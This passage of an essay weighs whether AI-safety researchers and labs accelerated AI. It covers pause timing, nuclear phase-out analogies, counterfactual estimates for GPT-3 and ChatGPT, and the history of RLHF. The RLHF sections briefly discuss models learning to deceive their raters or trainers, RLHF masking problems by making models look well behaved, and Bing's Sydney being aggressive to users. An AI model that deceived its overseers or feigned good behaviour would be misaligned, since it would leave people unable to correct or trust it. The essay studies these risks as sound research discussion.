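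### Speed on principle, and the pace of institutions

Supporters of effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, treat technological growth as good in itself. Evidence about risk could change Barnett's mind but not theirs, although he also favours a "presumption of liberty" and says he can't find a historical case in which caution on this scale was clearly vindicated. Caution was vindicated on a smaller scale in 1960 and 1961, when Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept thalidomide off the American market by asking for more evidence, while the drug caused thousands of birth defects elsewhere. But this required delaying only a single drug rather than restraining a whole industry.

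Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that the speed of AI research matters as much as either side supposes. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. In their example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years. Many people use this point only to dismiss the promise of AI or to defend the present system, whereas Kapoor and colleagues want to ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

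They also think AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake, because both expect superintelligence to sweep institutions aside. They prioritise resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. On this view, a lab that speeds up its models does less harm than Ngo fears and less good than Barnett hopes. If drug trials are the bottleneck, a year's delay in AI leads to far fewer than 62 million deaths, and reforming the trials might save more people than a better model would.

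### The syllogism turned round

A person who wants to slow AI down can also use the politician's syllogism: AI is dangerous, so we must do something; a pause is something; therefore we must pause. This argument also lacks the premise that the proposed action is better than the alternatives. The same reasoning would equally support a licensing law, a tax on data centres or a ban on chatbots.

Some people who want a ban do compare the options. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, conclude that every path to superintelligence by present methods ends in extinction. If they were right, a ban that worked would be an easy choice. Gyges disputes the comparison in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, arguing that AI is dangerous in roughly the way physics and biology are, and that campaigning for a ban makes it harder to win support for better measures, such as safety evaluations and conditions for releasing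 a model.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early, so that people decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. An exemption for national security could push the work into the military, where fewer outsiders can see it. Badly designed rules could slow down useful products with paperwork without reducing the real danger. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, building up an overhang. None of this proves that a pause would be bad, but anyone who proposes one should explain how it would avoid these outcomes.

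### Nuclear power after the accidents

Germany's nuclear phase-out is one of the best-measured examples of hurried caution. The Fukushima nuclear disaster began in Japan on 11 March 2011, and an estimated 250,000 people protested across Germany over the following weeks. Angela Merkel's government almost immediately suspended its plan to keep nuclear plants running for longer and took eight older reactors offline for testing. Although nothing about Germany's reactors had changed, the government had decided by May to close all of them by 2022, and the eight taken offline never restarted.

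Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly power plant records and a machine learning model to estimate how much electricity each plant would have produced if Germany had kept its nuclear plants open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The researchers put the cost to society at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They say a policymaker would have to greatly overestimate the risk or the cost of a nuclear accident to conclude that the closures were worth it. Their 2020 working paper gave a higher estimate of $12 billion a year, and Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes its figure of 1,100 extra deaths annually.

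The decision was less impulsive than it looks. An earlier government had planned to close all the reactors by 2022, and Merkel's government had postponed the last closure to the 2030s. In 2011 Germany returned to a version of the earlier plan, and only the immediate closure of eight reactors was rushed.

Japan shut down all its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident, which raised electricity prices. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people then used less energy and more of them died in very cold weather. It estimated that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident. According to their research brief for the Cato Institute (2020), the evacuation led to an estimated 1,232 deaths, while projections put eventual deaths from radiation at 130. The evacuation was itself a precaution, but we can't tell from these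 figures how many people radiation would have killed if everyone had stayed. The abstract of a later version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, includes the finding about cold weather but not the comparison with the accident.

#### Who was to blame

Estimates are far larger for the slowdown in building reactors after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, estimate that the slowdown led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, because countries burned more fossil fuel. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* quotes their estimate that the world has 389 fewer nuclear plants as a result. Makarin, Qian and Wang warn readers not to take the 318 million literally, and they could not put a value on the meltdowns the unbuilt plants might have had. But they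 also found that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and that such reactors have more accidents. Fear of nuclear accidents may therefore have made an accident at the remaining plants more likely.

Makarin and his co-authors attribute this to fossil fuel interests as well as public fear. In the United States, fossil fuel companies gave more to politicians after Chernobyl, and their donations became associated with votes against nuclear power. Newspapers that carried more fossil fuel advertising published more anti-nuclear articles. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear energy, but no more likely to raise other public safety issues. If this account is right, some of those who called for caution wanted to protect coal, oil and gas, and public fear gave them an opportunity to do so.

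Other researchers put more of the blame on economics and the nuclear industry. *Energy Realpolitik* (2008) accepts that slow, unpredictable licensing raised costs, but gives more weight to cheap oil and gas. MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* reports that changes to safety rules could account for only some of the excess cost over fifty years of construction. Later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first one. However, *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that local politics was correlated with the cost and building time of American nuclear plants but not of coal plants, which suggests that opposition did matter. Some of the rules also had good reasons. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* mentions a 1975 cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and concludes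 that nobody knows whether the growth in regulation was worth its cost.

Germany's reactor closures remain the clearest case, because researchers could measure what replaced the reactors. They show that a sincere response to a real danger can kill people when nobody gives enough weight to the alternative. We can't infer from them whether caution about AI would do the same, because nuclear accidents had happened often enough for people to estimate their harm, and none of them could have killed everyone.

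### Whether ignorance favours speed

Critics can use Barnett's own point about prediction to argue that if nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, nobody can foresee that speeding it up will turn out well. Barnett would agree, since he wants both sides to set the distant future aside. But extinction in the next few decades would kill people who are alive now, so it still counts even if we ignore the 10^23 future lives.

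The near-term benefits are also harder to predict than Barnett's comparison with housing policy suggests. We know how many people die each day, but not how many of them faster AI would save, or how soon. Ageing has no cure yet, and the forecast that AI will find one is as untested as the forecast that AI will escape human control. Uncertainty about the long run therefore removes one argument for delay, but it isn't a reason to speed up. Whether delay is worthwhile still depends on how large the risk is and how much a delay would reduce it.

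### Whether delay can be undone

Advocates of caution often say that we can end a delay whenever we like, but can't recover from extinction. They are right about extinction, but a delay is reversible only for society as a whole, not for the people who die during it.

Bostrom's 2026 paper focuses on this harm. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette, because we are already dying. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching now and never, and a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, launching gives the longer life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would drop to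 33%.

Safety research can also reduce the risk while people wait. By Bostrom's formula, if the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk has fallen to 19%. Waiting another year would lower it by just under two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die during that year who would have survived an earlier launch. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is only eight months.

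A rule that permits a 19% chance of killing everyone may seem monstrous, and it follows partly from counting only people who already exist. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not endorse counting only those people, all things considered. Someone who also cares about future generations would lose little by waiting a few more decades and could lose everything by launching too soon, so the reversibility argument is strong for them. It is weak for an 80-year-old who cares only about people now alive.

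Delays can also outlast their purpose. Germany took eight reactors offline for testing and never switched them back on. Bostrom worries that a temporary pause on AI could likewise become permanent, which he calls a "permaban". He compares society to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Even if nobody procrastinates, the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, because others will have replaced them by the time they grow old. A permanent ban is still easier to reverse than extinction, because a later generation can repeal it. But if a ban lasted a century, nearly everyone alive today would die before it ended.

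How easily a pause ends depends on its design. If a leading lab slows down to use up its lead over competitors, the pause ends when one of them catches up. A government moratorium can last much longer, especially if it grows out of a movement that regards superintelligence as shameful. A tightly enforced global ban is the most likely to become permanent, because the work would have nowhere to continue.

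Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly, then pause briefly before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the real system, with the best progress in the first weeks or months and good progress for about another year. But labs that race to AGI may reach it at about the same time. Bostrom notes that the leading lab, whichever it is, is only a few months ahead. A lab could use that lead for the first burst of safety work, but it would have to give up most of the following year's work unless its rivals also agreed to pause.

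### The part of the argument that survives

If faster AI is good on balance, the worried people who sped it up did no net harm, though their reasoning may still have been as bad as Hacker's. The claim that speeding AI up is easier than steering it would be unaffected, because the reasons for it don't depend on whether faster AI is good or bad.

Nuclear power shows that the imbalance doesn't hold for every technology. Germany took eight reactors offline within days or weeks, while American regulators need six or seven years to approve a new one. Since the 1980s, companies around the world have abandoned 90 reactors during construction. A reactor needs a licence, a site and many years of political support, so its opponents have many chances to stop it. AI developers have faced far fewer such obstacles, and even if governments created similar ones, practical difficulties would remain. But if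 a lab needed as many permissions to train a model as a company needs to build a reactor, speeding AI up could become the harder task.

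## Would the same progress have come anyway?

The people who worried about AI deserve credit or blame only for the speed they added. If other companies would have built the same systems at the same time, the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not speed AI up. The dispute is mainly about large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, because the current race grew out of them.

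### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, a design for neural networks that makes good use of many chips at once. At OpenAI, Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever used it to build GPT-1, a language model that hardly anybody noticed. GPT-2 followed in February 2019. With 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, it was one of the largest language models of its day.

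According to Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, GPT-2 also helped OpenAI fund its successor. Microsoft was considering an investment, and Bill Gates was the last senior doubter. In April 2019 a few researchers showed Gates an improved version that could summarise documents and more or less answer questions. The demonstration persuaded him just enough, and Microsoft invested $1 billion and supplied a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips.

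Dario Amodei, who had led the work on GPT-2 with Radford, wanted to train the next model on all 10,000 chips at once. At the time, a few dozen chips was considered a lot, and some of his colleagues thought a gradual approach would be more scientific. But Sutskever wanted to test his belief in larger models, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible, so Amodei got his way.

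In January 2020, Amodei published a paper on scaling laws with several colleagues, three of whom later founded Anthropic with him. It described how a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as developers add parameters, training data and computing power. A lab could use these curves to estimate a much larger model's error before paying to train it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a paper by Anthropic researchers, explained that the curves predict the overall error well, but not which particular abilities a model will have.

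OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2 and ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. In June OpenAI began letting outside developers use it, and excitement grew when they posted examples of what it could do.

By then Geoffrey Irving had left OpenAI for DeepMind, in October 2019, and taken the idea with him. Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* that DeepMind had paid little attention to GPT-1 or even GPT-2. Hassabis thought language was of limited use to a system with no experience of the world, and DeepMind's secretive AGI team was training agents in virtual environments, including a huge game world where the agents were supposed to hunt and eat each other. Irving circulated a paper called "Language Is Enough", which argued that text contains the knowledge of people who do have experience of the world. He also knew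 that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, but he wasn't free to say so. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* dates Gopher to December 2020, seven months after GPT-3, and rates Gopher as the better model.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In Hao's account, Google's leaders treated it as a "code red" threat to their business and merged their AI groups. Mark Zuckerberg regretted sitting out the trend and turned Meta's full resources to it. Chinese companies and investors could now see how such a model might make money, and they began enthusiastically funding very large ones.

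### Evidence that rivals would have waited

The case for a large effect is that these companies had been reluctant to invest heavily in large models before. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google Research, had urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not adopt the idea until after ChatGPT. Meta's researchers had asked for resources to build large language models, but their leaders were uninterested, so they gathered what chips they could. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China, however good, would have received $1 billion to build something without explaining clearly what it would be for. Hao concludes that only OpenAI, with its billionaire backers and Altman's talent for raising money, could have started the race to build ever-larger models.

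In 2025, a critic of Anthropic's founders called them "moderate accelerationists". The critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles. Without an improved GPT-2 to show Gates, for example, Microsoft might not have invested, and OpenAI might not have been able to afford GPT-3. The critic warns that this analysis is not balanced and concedes that Amodei's circle did not build the models alone, since Sutskever officially directed the scaling and Radford had made no public commitment to safety.

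This concession matters because imagining OpenAI without its worried researchers is different from imagining that OpenAI never existed. If Amodei had refused to work on GPT-3, Sutskever would probably have gone ahead anyway, perhaps in the smaller steps that some colleagues preferred. But Altman and Musk founded OpenAI partly because they were worried about Google, so without that worry Sutskever might have had no OpenAI to join.

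People who feared AGI had a reason to notice early how it might arrive. According to *What just happened?*, Amodei wrote a long, never-released document around 2018 arguing that AI progress came mostly from "a big blob of compute". In 2019 Jan Leike, then on DeepMind's safety team, gave a talk there suggesting that AGI might be about six years away. Ngo thinks Shane Legg was almost the only other person at DeepMind who was sympathetic. Amodei and Leike expected AGI too soon, but they were closer than most of their colleagues. If few people believed in scale and an unusual share of them were safety researchers, progress would have been noticeably slower without them.

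### Evidence that the models were coming anyway

Ngo still thinks Hao is wrong that large language models could only have come from OpenAI, and that she doesn't take Moore's law seriously enough. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which makes computing steadily cheaper. An experiment that a company thinks is too expensive today may be affordable a few years later.

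By one estimate, the final training run for GPT-3 cost about $12 million. Two years later, Meta trained OPT-175B, an open model of the same size and similar ability, for about $1.7 million. If costs kept falling at that rate, a run would become ten times cheaper in about two years and four months. If costs only halved every two years, the same drop would take more than six and a half years. So even if we knew exactly how much Google or Meta had been willing to spend in 2020, our estimate of the delay would depend heavily on which rate we used.

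The faster rate probably exaggerates how quickly the price would have fallen without OpenAI. Meta already knew that a model like GPT-3 would work, and it used Megatron-LM, Nvidia's free software for training very large models. According to *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022), Nvidia's engineers had to spend time developing training tools because OpenAI had not explained or released its own. They might have done this work later, or less thoroughly, if GPT-3 had not created wide demand for such tools.

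Google was closer to building a model like GPT-3 than Hao's account suggests. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, it described a chatbot called Meena. By Cottier's figures, training Meena took more than a third as much computation as training GPT-3. Cottier also lists nine models comparable to GPT-3 that other developers had built by 2022, all before ChatGPT was released. Two came from DeepMind, two from Google, and others from South Korea, Israel and China.

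These models show that rivals were training large language models before ChatGPT came out. They reorganised their companies around them only after its release, and the list doesn't contradict that part of Hao's reporting. But all nine models came after GPT-3, so we can't tell from the list alone how many of their developers would have built them without OpenAI's example.

### Estimates in months

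Cottier has made the most careful attempt to put a number on the speed-up. He first estimated when people in the field would have expected a model like GPT-3, and combined three answers:

- The average trend in training computation pointed to June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3 appeared.
- The largest models often run well ahead of the average. Allowing for this reduced the gap to 2 months.
- A researcher who had trained large language models guessed that GPT-3 pushed other labs in this direction about 12 months early.

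Cottier weighted these answers at 30%, 50% and 20%, which gives a combined estimate of about 11 months (0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12), with a 90% confidence interval of 5 to 17 months. The second answer alone would put GPT-3 only 2 months off schedule.

A surprising model doesn't necessarily hurry anyone else, but Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work on larger language models at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He could not separate the effect of inside information from the effects of the GPT-3 paper and the later excitement. Irving told him that DeepMind's researchers had begun to build larger models soon after Irving arrived, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

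Rivals learned from GPT-3 mainly that such a large model was worth building. A well-staffed lab that knows a method works can fill in most of the details itself. *Publication decisions for large language models*, from the same research project, estimates that if OpenAI had published GPT-3's training code beforehand, Meta would have finished OPT-175B only two weeks sooner, and EleutherAI, which had fewer experienced people, would have finished its smaller model two months sooner.

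The most useful estimates of ChatGPT's effect come from an argument in early 2023 between Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Habryka guessed that the effect was equivalent to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, an increase of 2% to 5% on his estimate of $200 billion to $500 billion for total investment that year. Christiano had thought the $10 billion figure unreasonable until he saw how broadly Habryka defined investment. He then estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

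Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought each dollar of the new money would speed up AGI perhaps three to five times as much as a typical dollar of AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building AGI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. Neither man yet knew how large the investment boom would become. But Christiano thought people would soon have learned how good language models were even without ChatGPT, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4, which it did in March 2023. If so, much of the boom would still have come, a few months later.

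They also disagreed about how history works. Christiano tends to credit underlying conditions such as better chips, while Habryka gives more weight to particular events. Christiano objected that if ChatGPT, the transformer, Microsoft's money and Google's hesitation each explained a huge share of AI investment, the shares would add up to far more than 100%. He then offered a partial defence of Habryka. The variances of independent causes add up, and variance is the square of the typical deviation. If investment typically differs from expectations by $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each shift it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². One product launch could therefore have a large effect without being the main reason for the boom.

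Other people have made rougher guesses about whole organisations. In 2023 a forum commenter estimated that Anthropic had already brought advanced AI three to five months closer by putting pressure on OpenAI to improve its products. A reader of *What just happened?* put the AI safety community's entire effect at 24 to 48 months at most.

| What we imagine removing | What would have come later | Estimated delay |
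|---|---|---|
| Rivals' knowledge of GPT-3 (Cottier) | Larger language models at DeepMind and Google | 6 months (1 to 18) |
| The release of ChatGPT (Christiano) | AGI | 1 to 4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT (Habryka) | AGI | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Anthropic, up to 2023 (a forum commenter) | Advanced AI | 3 to 5 months |
| OpenAI (the critic of Anthropic's founders) | A product like ChatGPT | At least a few years |
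| The AI safety community's contribution (a reader of *What just happened?*) | AI progress in general | At most 2 to 4 years |

Only the estimates for GPT-3 come from a systematic study, and even those rely on personal judgement. The rows also measure different things, and getting ChatGPT a month sooner does not necessarily bring AGI a month closer. Still, the guesses are more consistent than they first appear, because they are mostly weeks or months for a single model or product and years for an organisation or a community.

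### Why it is hard to check

We can test the claim that "someone else would have done it" only indirectly. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* recommends one such test, looking for multiple discovery, to judge how much a decision mattered. If two people or teams reach the same result independently at about the same time, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus, the result would probably have come with only one of them.

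The test works poorly for language models because the teams weren't independent. In 2019 Nvidia trained Megatron, a model with 8 billion parameters, but based it heavily on GPT-2. DeepMind started Gopher under a researcher who had just come from OpenAI and wanted larger models partly for his safety research. Google's Meena is better evidence because it came before GPT-3 and Google had invented the transformer. It suggests that Google could have built something like GPT-3 fairly soon, but not that its leaders would have paid for it.

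People at OpenAI thought their rivals were close. The company kept GPT-3 secret for months before it published the paper, and in an interview that Cottier quotes, a senior employee remembered the wait as nerve-racking because another group might have published first. This fear could mean that the same result was about to appear elsewhere, or that people in a race overestimate how close their rivals are, which would make them go faster than they need to.

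Even the actual history is uncertain. Mallaby says Amodei, Irving and Christiano supported the rapid scaling that set off the race, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. Ngo also had to withdraw his complaint about how Amodei handled the scaling laws paper. If we can't be sure what these people wanted in 2019, we should be even less sure what their rivals would have done without them.

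The claim is also too easy to defend without a date, because somebody will eventually build almost anything that is possible and profitable. A lab that uses it to justify going ahead should say who else would build the same system and when. The lab is adding little speed if Google would build the system within three months, but a great deal if Google would take five years.

### When every lab points to the others

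According to Amodei, Anthropic had a usable version of Claude before ChatGPT came out but held it back for fear of speeding up the race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, so anyone at Anthropic who had predicted that another lab would release a chatbot anyway would have been right. But as Ngo points out, labs that all reason this way can together speed up AI a lot.

Suppose lab A would release a good chatbot in January, lab B in April and lab C in July of the same year, and no other company would release one until three years after A. If only A drops out, the first good chatbot arrives three months later. If only B or only C drops out, the date doesn't change. Each lab can therefore truthfully say that it sped up the chatbot's arrival by three months at most. But if all three drop out, the chatbot arrives 36 months later, and the labs' separate effects add up to only 3 of those months.

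Game theorists have a standard way to divide such a total, called the Shapley value. It averages what each lab adds when it joins the race, across every order in which the labs could have joined. Here it assigns 14.5 months to A, 11.5 to B and 10 to C. B and C get a large share even though neither could have changed the date by dropping out alone, because each would have started the race if the others had not.

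This way of sharing responsibility doesn't determine what A should do. If B and C will go ahead whatever happens, A can delay the chatbot by only three months, and should compare that delay with the good it expects to do by being first. But real labs don't decide independently. If A's staff find "someone else will do it" convincing, they should expect B's and C's staff to find it convincing too, and the three groups could discuss it. Although they can fairly treat the outside company's date as fixed, they can't all treat one another's dates as fixed and then conclude that none of them caused the 36 months.

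### A sooner date and a different leader

A new lab can change which company leads, when progress arrives, or both. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude probably had little effect on when the public got a good chatbot, but it had a large effect on which company became famous for one. One reader of *What just happened?* thinks that if Anthropic had released first, his grandmother would now be using Claude and the company would have more influence over the public and politicians.

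OpenAI probably changed both who led AI development and how soon progress came. Without it, Google would most likely have led, since it had the transformer, Meena and far more money, and it would probably have moved later. Whether the change of leader was worth the lost time depends on how much more careful OpenAI was than Google would have been.

A lab can't easily claim that leading brings a large benefit but has almost no effect on when the model arrives. If a rival would have built the same model three months later, the lab has only about three months to do anything useful with its lead. If the rival would have taken two years longer, the lab has probably brought the model forward by about two years. The lab could avoid this by building the model and telling nobody, as Amodei proposed to do for a while with GPT-3, but then it has to give up the fame and the customers that would fund the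 next model.

Publication also shortens the lead. DeepMind had a better model seven months after OpenAI described GPT-3. If knowing about GPT-3 sped DeepMind up by six months, as Cottier guesses, DeepMind would otherwise have taken 13 months, so publication cut OpenAI's lead by almost half.

A new lab can also bring in more competitors, even if it hardly changes when the progress arrives. This was one of Habryka's main worries about ChatGPT. He thought Google and Microsoft, as very large companies with a lot of momentum, would be less careful than the people then running the AGI labs, and that governments would find it harder to regulate AI once both companies were fully committed to it. Altman had wanted someone other than Google to develop AI first in 2015, but seven years later his company's release of ChatGPT led Google to commit fully to competing.

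## Does alignment research add more safety than speed?

Bringing AI forward by a few months could still be worthwhile if the people who did it learned enough about making AI safe. The best-documented test of this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which alignment researchers developed as a step towards controlling advanced AI. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, and alignment researchers have argued ever since about whether it did more for safety or for speed.

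### How RLHF works

After its first training, a language model only continues text. If someone asks it for a soup recipe, it may write another request for a soup recipe, because on web forums one request often follows another. RLHF turns it into a model that tries to answer.

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a paid rater picks the better one.
2. Engineers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which reads an answer and predicts how much raters would like it.
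3. The language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely in future.

If the reward model scores answer A as *r*(A) and answer B as *r*(B), the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Engineers adjust the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible under this formula. The model can then score millions of answers that no person has read.

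The language model might get high scores by writing strange text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model, equal to β × ln(*p*(new) / *p*(old)), where *p*(new) and *p*(old) are the probabilities that the new and original models would write that answer. If the new model is ten times as likely to write it and β is 0.1, the answer loses 0.23 points. The penalty doesn't fix the basic weakness of RLHF, which is that it rewards whatever raters like, even when they are wrong.

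The inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) called it alignment work because people often can't write down what they want but can recognise it when they see it. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, without a formula for a good backflip. Paul Christiano, who led much of the work at OpenAI, first wrote about the approach in 2015. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he recalls that most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought human judgements were too expensive to train on. He considered testing the idea with simulated judgements, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real people.

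Christiano expected simple versions of RLHF to run into trouble with advanced systems, because people can't reliably judge a plan whose consequences they don't understand. He wanted to get the basic method working so that researchers could build better methods on it. Candidates included debate between two AI systems, iterated amplification, which would give the human judge AI assistants, and recursive reward modelling, which would train AI systems to help people evaluate the next system.

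### From experiment to product

OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3 and announced the result, InstructGPT, in January 2022. When its raters compared answers to requests submitted by customers, they preferred those of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The computing power needed to run a model grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters, so OpenAI could give customers something they liked better at a small fraction of the cost.

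WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, already had the question-and-answer format and RLHF training that ChatGPT later used. According to *What just happened?*, ChatGPT also inherited much of WebGPT's code but dropped the browsing, which was unreliable.

Geoffrey Irving led DeepMind's development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The Sparrow paper's title described the work as improving alignment, but it later proved important for Google's Gemini models too. Demis Hassabis had expected the project to fail because it seemed too easy, but he said afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

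In its first paper, Anthropic set out to train an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, and in a second paper it used RLHF to do so. Ngo objects that including "helpful" made ordinary product development count as alignment. He also thinks "harmless" mostly meant avoiding offensive or politically sensitive statements, which has little to do with whether people can control a superintelligence. Anthropic later replaced many of the human ratings used in RLHF with AI ratings.

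Like Christiano and Irving, Jan Leike, who proposed recursive reward modelling, had justified RLHF as preparation for a better way of supervising AI. Ngo says the better way more or less never came. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on the problem, and neither went very far. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, is more positive. He says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that basic methods for supervising stronger systems have worked better than he expected, although people have put less effort into them than he had hoped.

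Some safety researchers at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer path to AGI than systems trained mainly by reinforcement learning. Alignment researchers at all three companies then scaled up language models and added reinforcement learning to them. Ngo takes this as significant evidence that the original argument was insincere. But someone could reasonably fear an agent that learns everything by trial and error and still accept a small amount of reinforcement learning on top of a model that has learned mostly from human text.

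### What the raters' preference shows

The InstructGPT result is good evidence that RLHF removed a commercial obstacle. GPT-3 already had many of the abilities customers wanted, but it often failed to use them when asked. Evaluators preferred the small InstructGPT model's answers, even though it had less knowledge, because it followed instructions.

The result is weaker evidence on whether RLHF was necessary, which is the question that divides Christiano from his critics. OpenAI first trained the InstructGPT models to imitate answers that people had written, which is supervised learning, and then applied RLHF. For its headline result, OpenAI compared InstructGPT with the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had neither kind of training. Ngo describes the 175-billion-parameter model as having had the supervised training, which would make the comparison a direct test of what RLHF added.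 In OpenAI's tests, raters placed models that had only the supervised training between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, so supervised learning alone would have captured some of the improvement, but not all of it.

Beth Barnes's objection that the small model had learned the tastes of particular raters is only partly convincing. Raters who had supplied no training data had about the same preferences. But OpenAI had hired both groups for the same job, and other people might have had different preferences.

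InstructGPT also made some safety progress. On tasks based on a given text, such as summarising it, InstructGPT models made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Customers would pay for that improvement, and anyone who wants honest AI should welcome it. But we can't infer from it whether RLHF would keep a system honest once the system was clever enough to fool its raters.

### Christiano's defence and the objections to it

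Christiano still stands behind his work on RLHF because he thinks it is hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before solving the basic ones. Researchers who warn that RLHF will eventually fail in some way will persuade few people until somebody has built it and seen the failure. He also thinks safety researchers need practice implementing ideas, because otherwise they may dismiss a plan as too complicated when it is only slightly more complicated than RLHF.

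Some critics worry that RLHF hides problems by training models to look well behaved. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without it, or with deliberately weak supervisors whose mistakes a better supervisor can catch. He says companies without RLHF would have covered up the same problems with cruder fixes. He compares holding back RLHF to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and voters turn against them.

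He concedes that if training AI on human evaluations can't work for advanced systems, even with improvements, then most of the benefits he claims for RLHF aren't real. But he doesn't think anyone has shown that it can't work. He thinks the arguments that such systems will learn to deceive their trainers make the danger plausible but don't justify 90% confidence in it.

#### How much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF

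Oliver Habryka's main objection is that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so it was mostly responsible for ChatGPT's success and the race that followed. He argued that no other capabilities-focused lab had set up its own RLHF training by the time ChatGPT came out, two and a half years after GPT-3. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI. He didn't mention Sparrow, but Irving had also come from OpenAI, so Sparrow is weak evidence that RLHF was about to appear independently.

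Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues instead of RLHF. He had seen comparisons suggesting a real but modest difference between two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which used supervised learning, and text-davinci-003, which used RLHF. In his view, ChatGPT caused a sensation because OpenAI had trained it as a conversational assistant and made it easy for anyone to try, when people had not noticed how good language models already were.

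That comparison also has problems. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* explained that text-davinci-002 had apparently learned from the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest, so it had also benefited from human feedback. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying data between the two versions.

Habryka later cited Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023, as better evidence. Sydney was aggressive towards users, and Habryka judged it economically unviable. He relied on a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had used supervised training, the next best technique, instead of RLHF. If the guess was right, Sydney shows that supervised training was a poor substitute at the time. But it was one product, built in a few months, and Microsoft might have done better with more time.

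Habryka also complained that the defence of RLHF had changed. He said that before ChatGPT, people told him their RLHF work mattered because it might not happen otherwise, but afterwards they said somebody would have done it anyway. Another commenter concluded that if the work was inevitable, so were its safety benefits. The reply was that it still matters whether something is done sooner or differently. This applies to the harms as well as the benefits.

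#### The size of the cost

Christiano "wildly" guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who sped AI up most, though not the top ten. He thinks he increased the pace of progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

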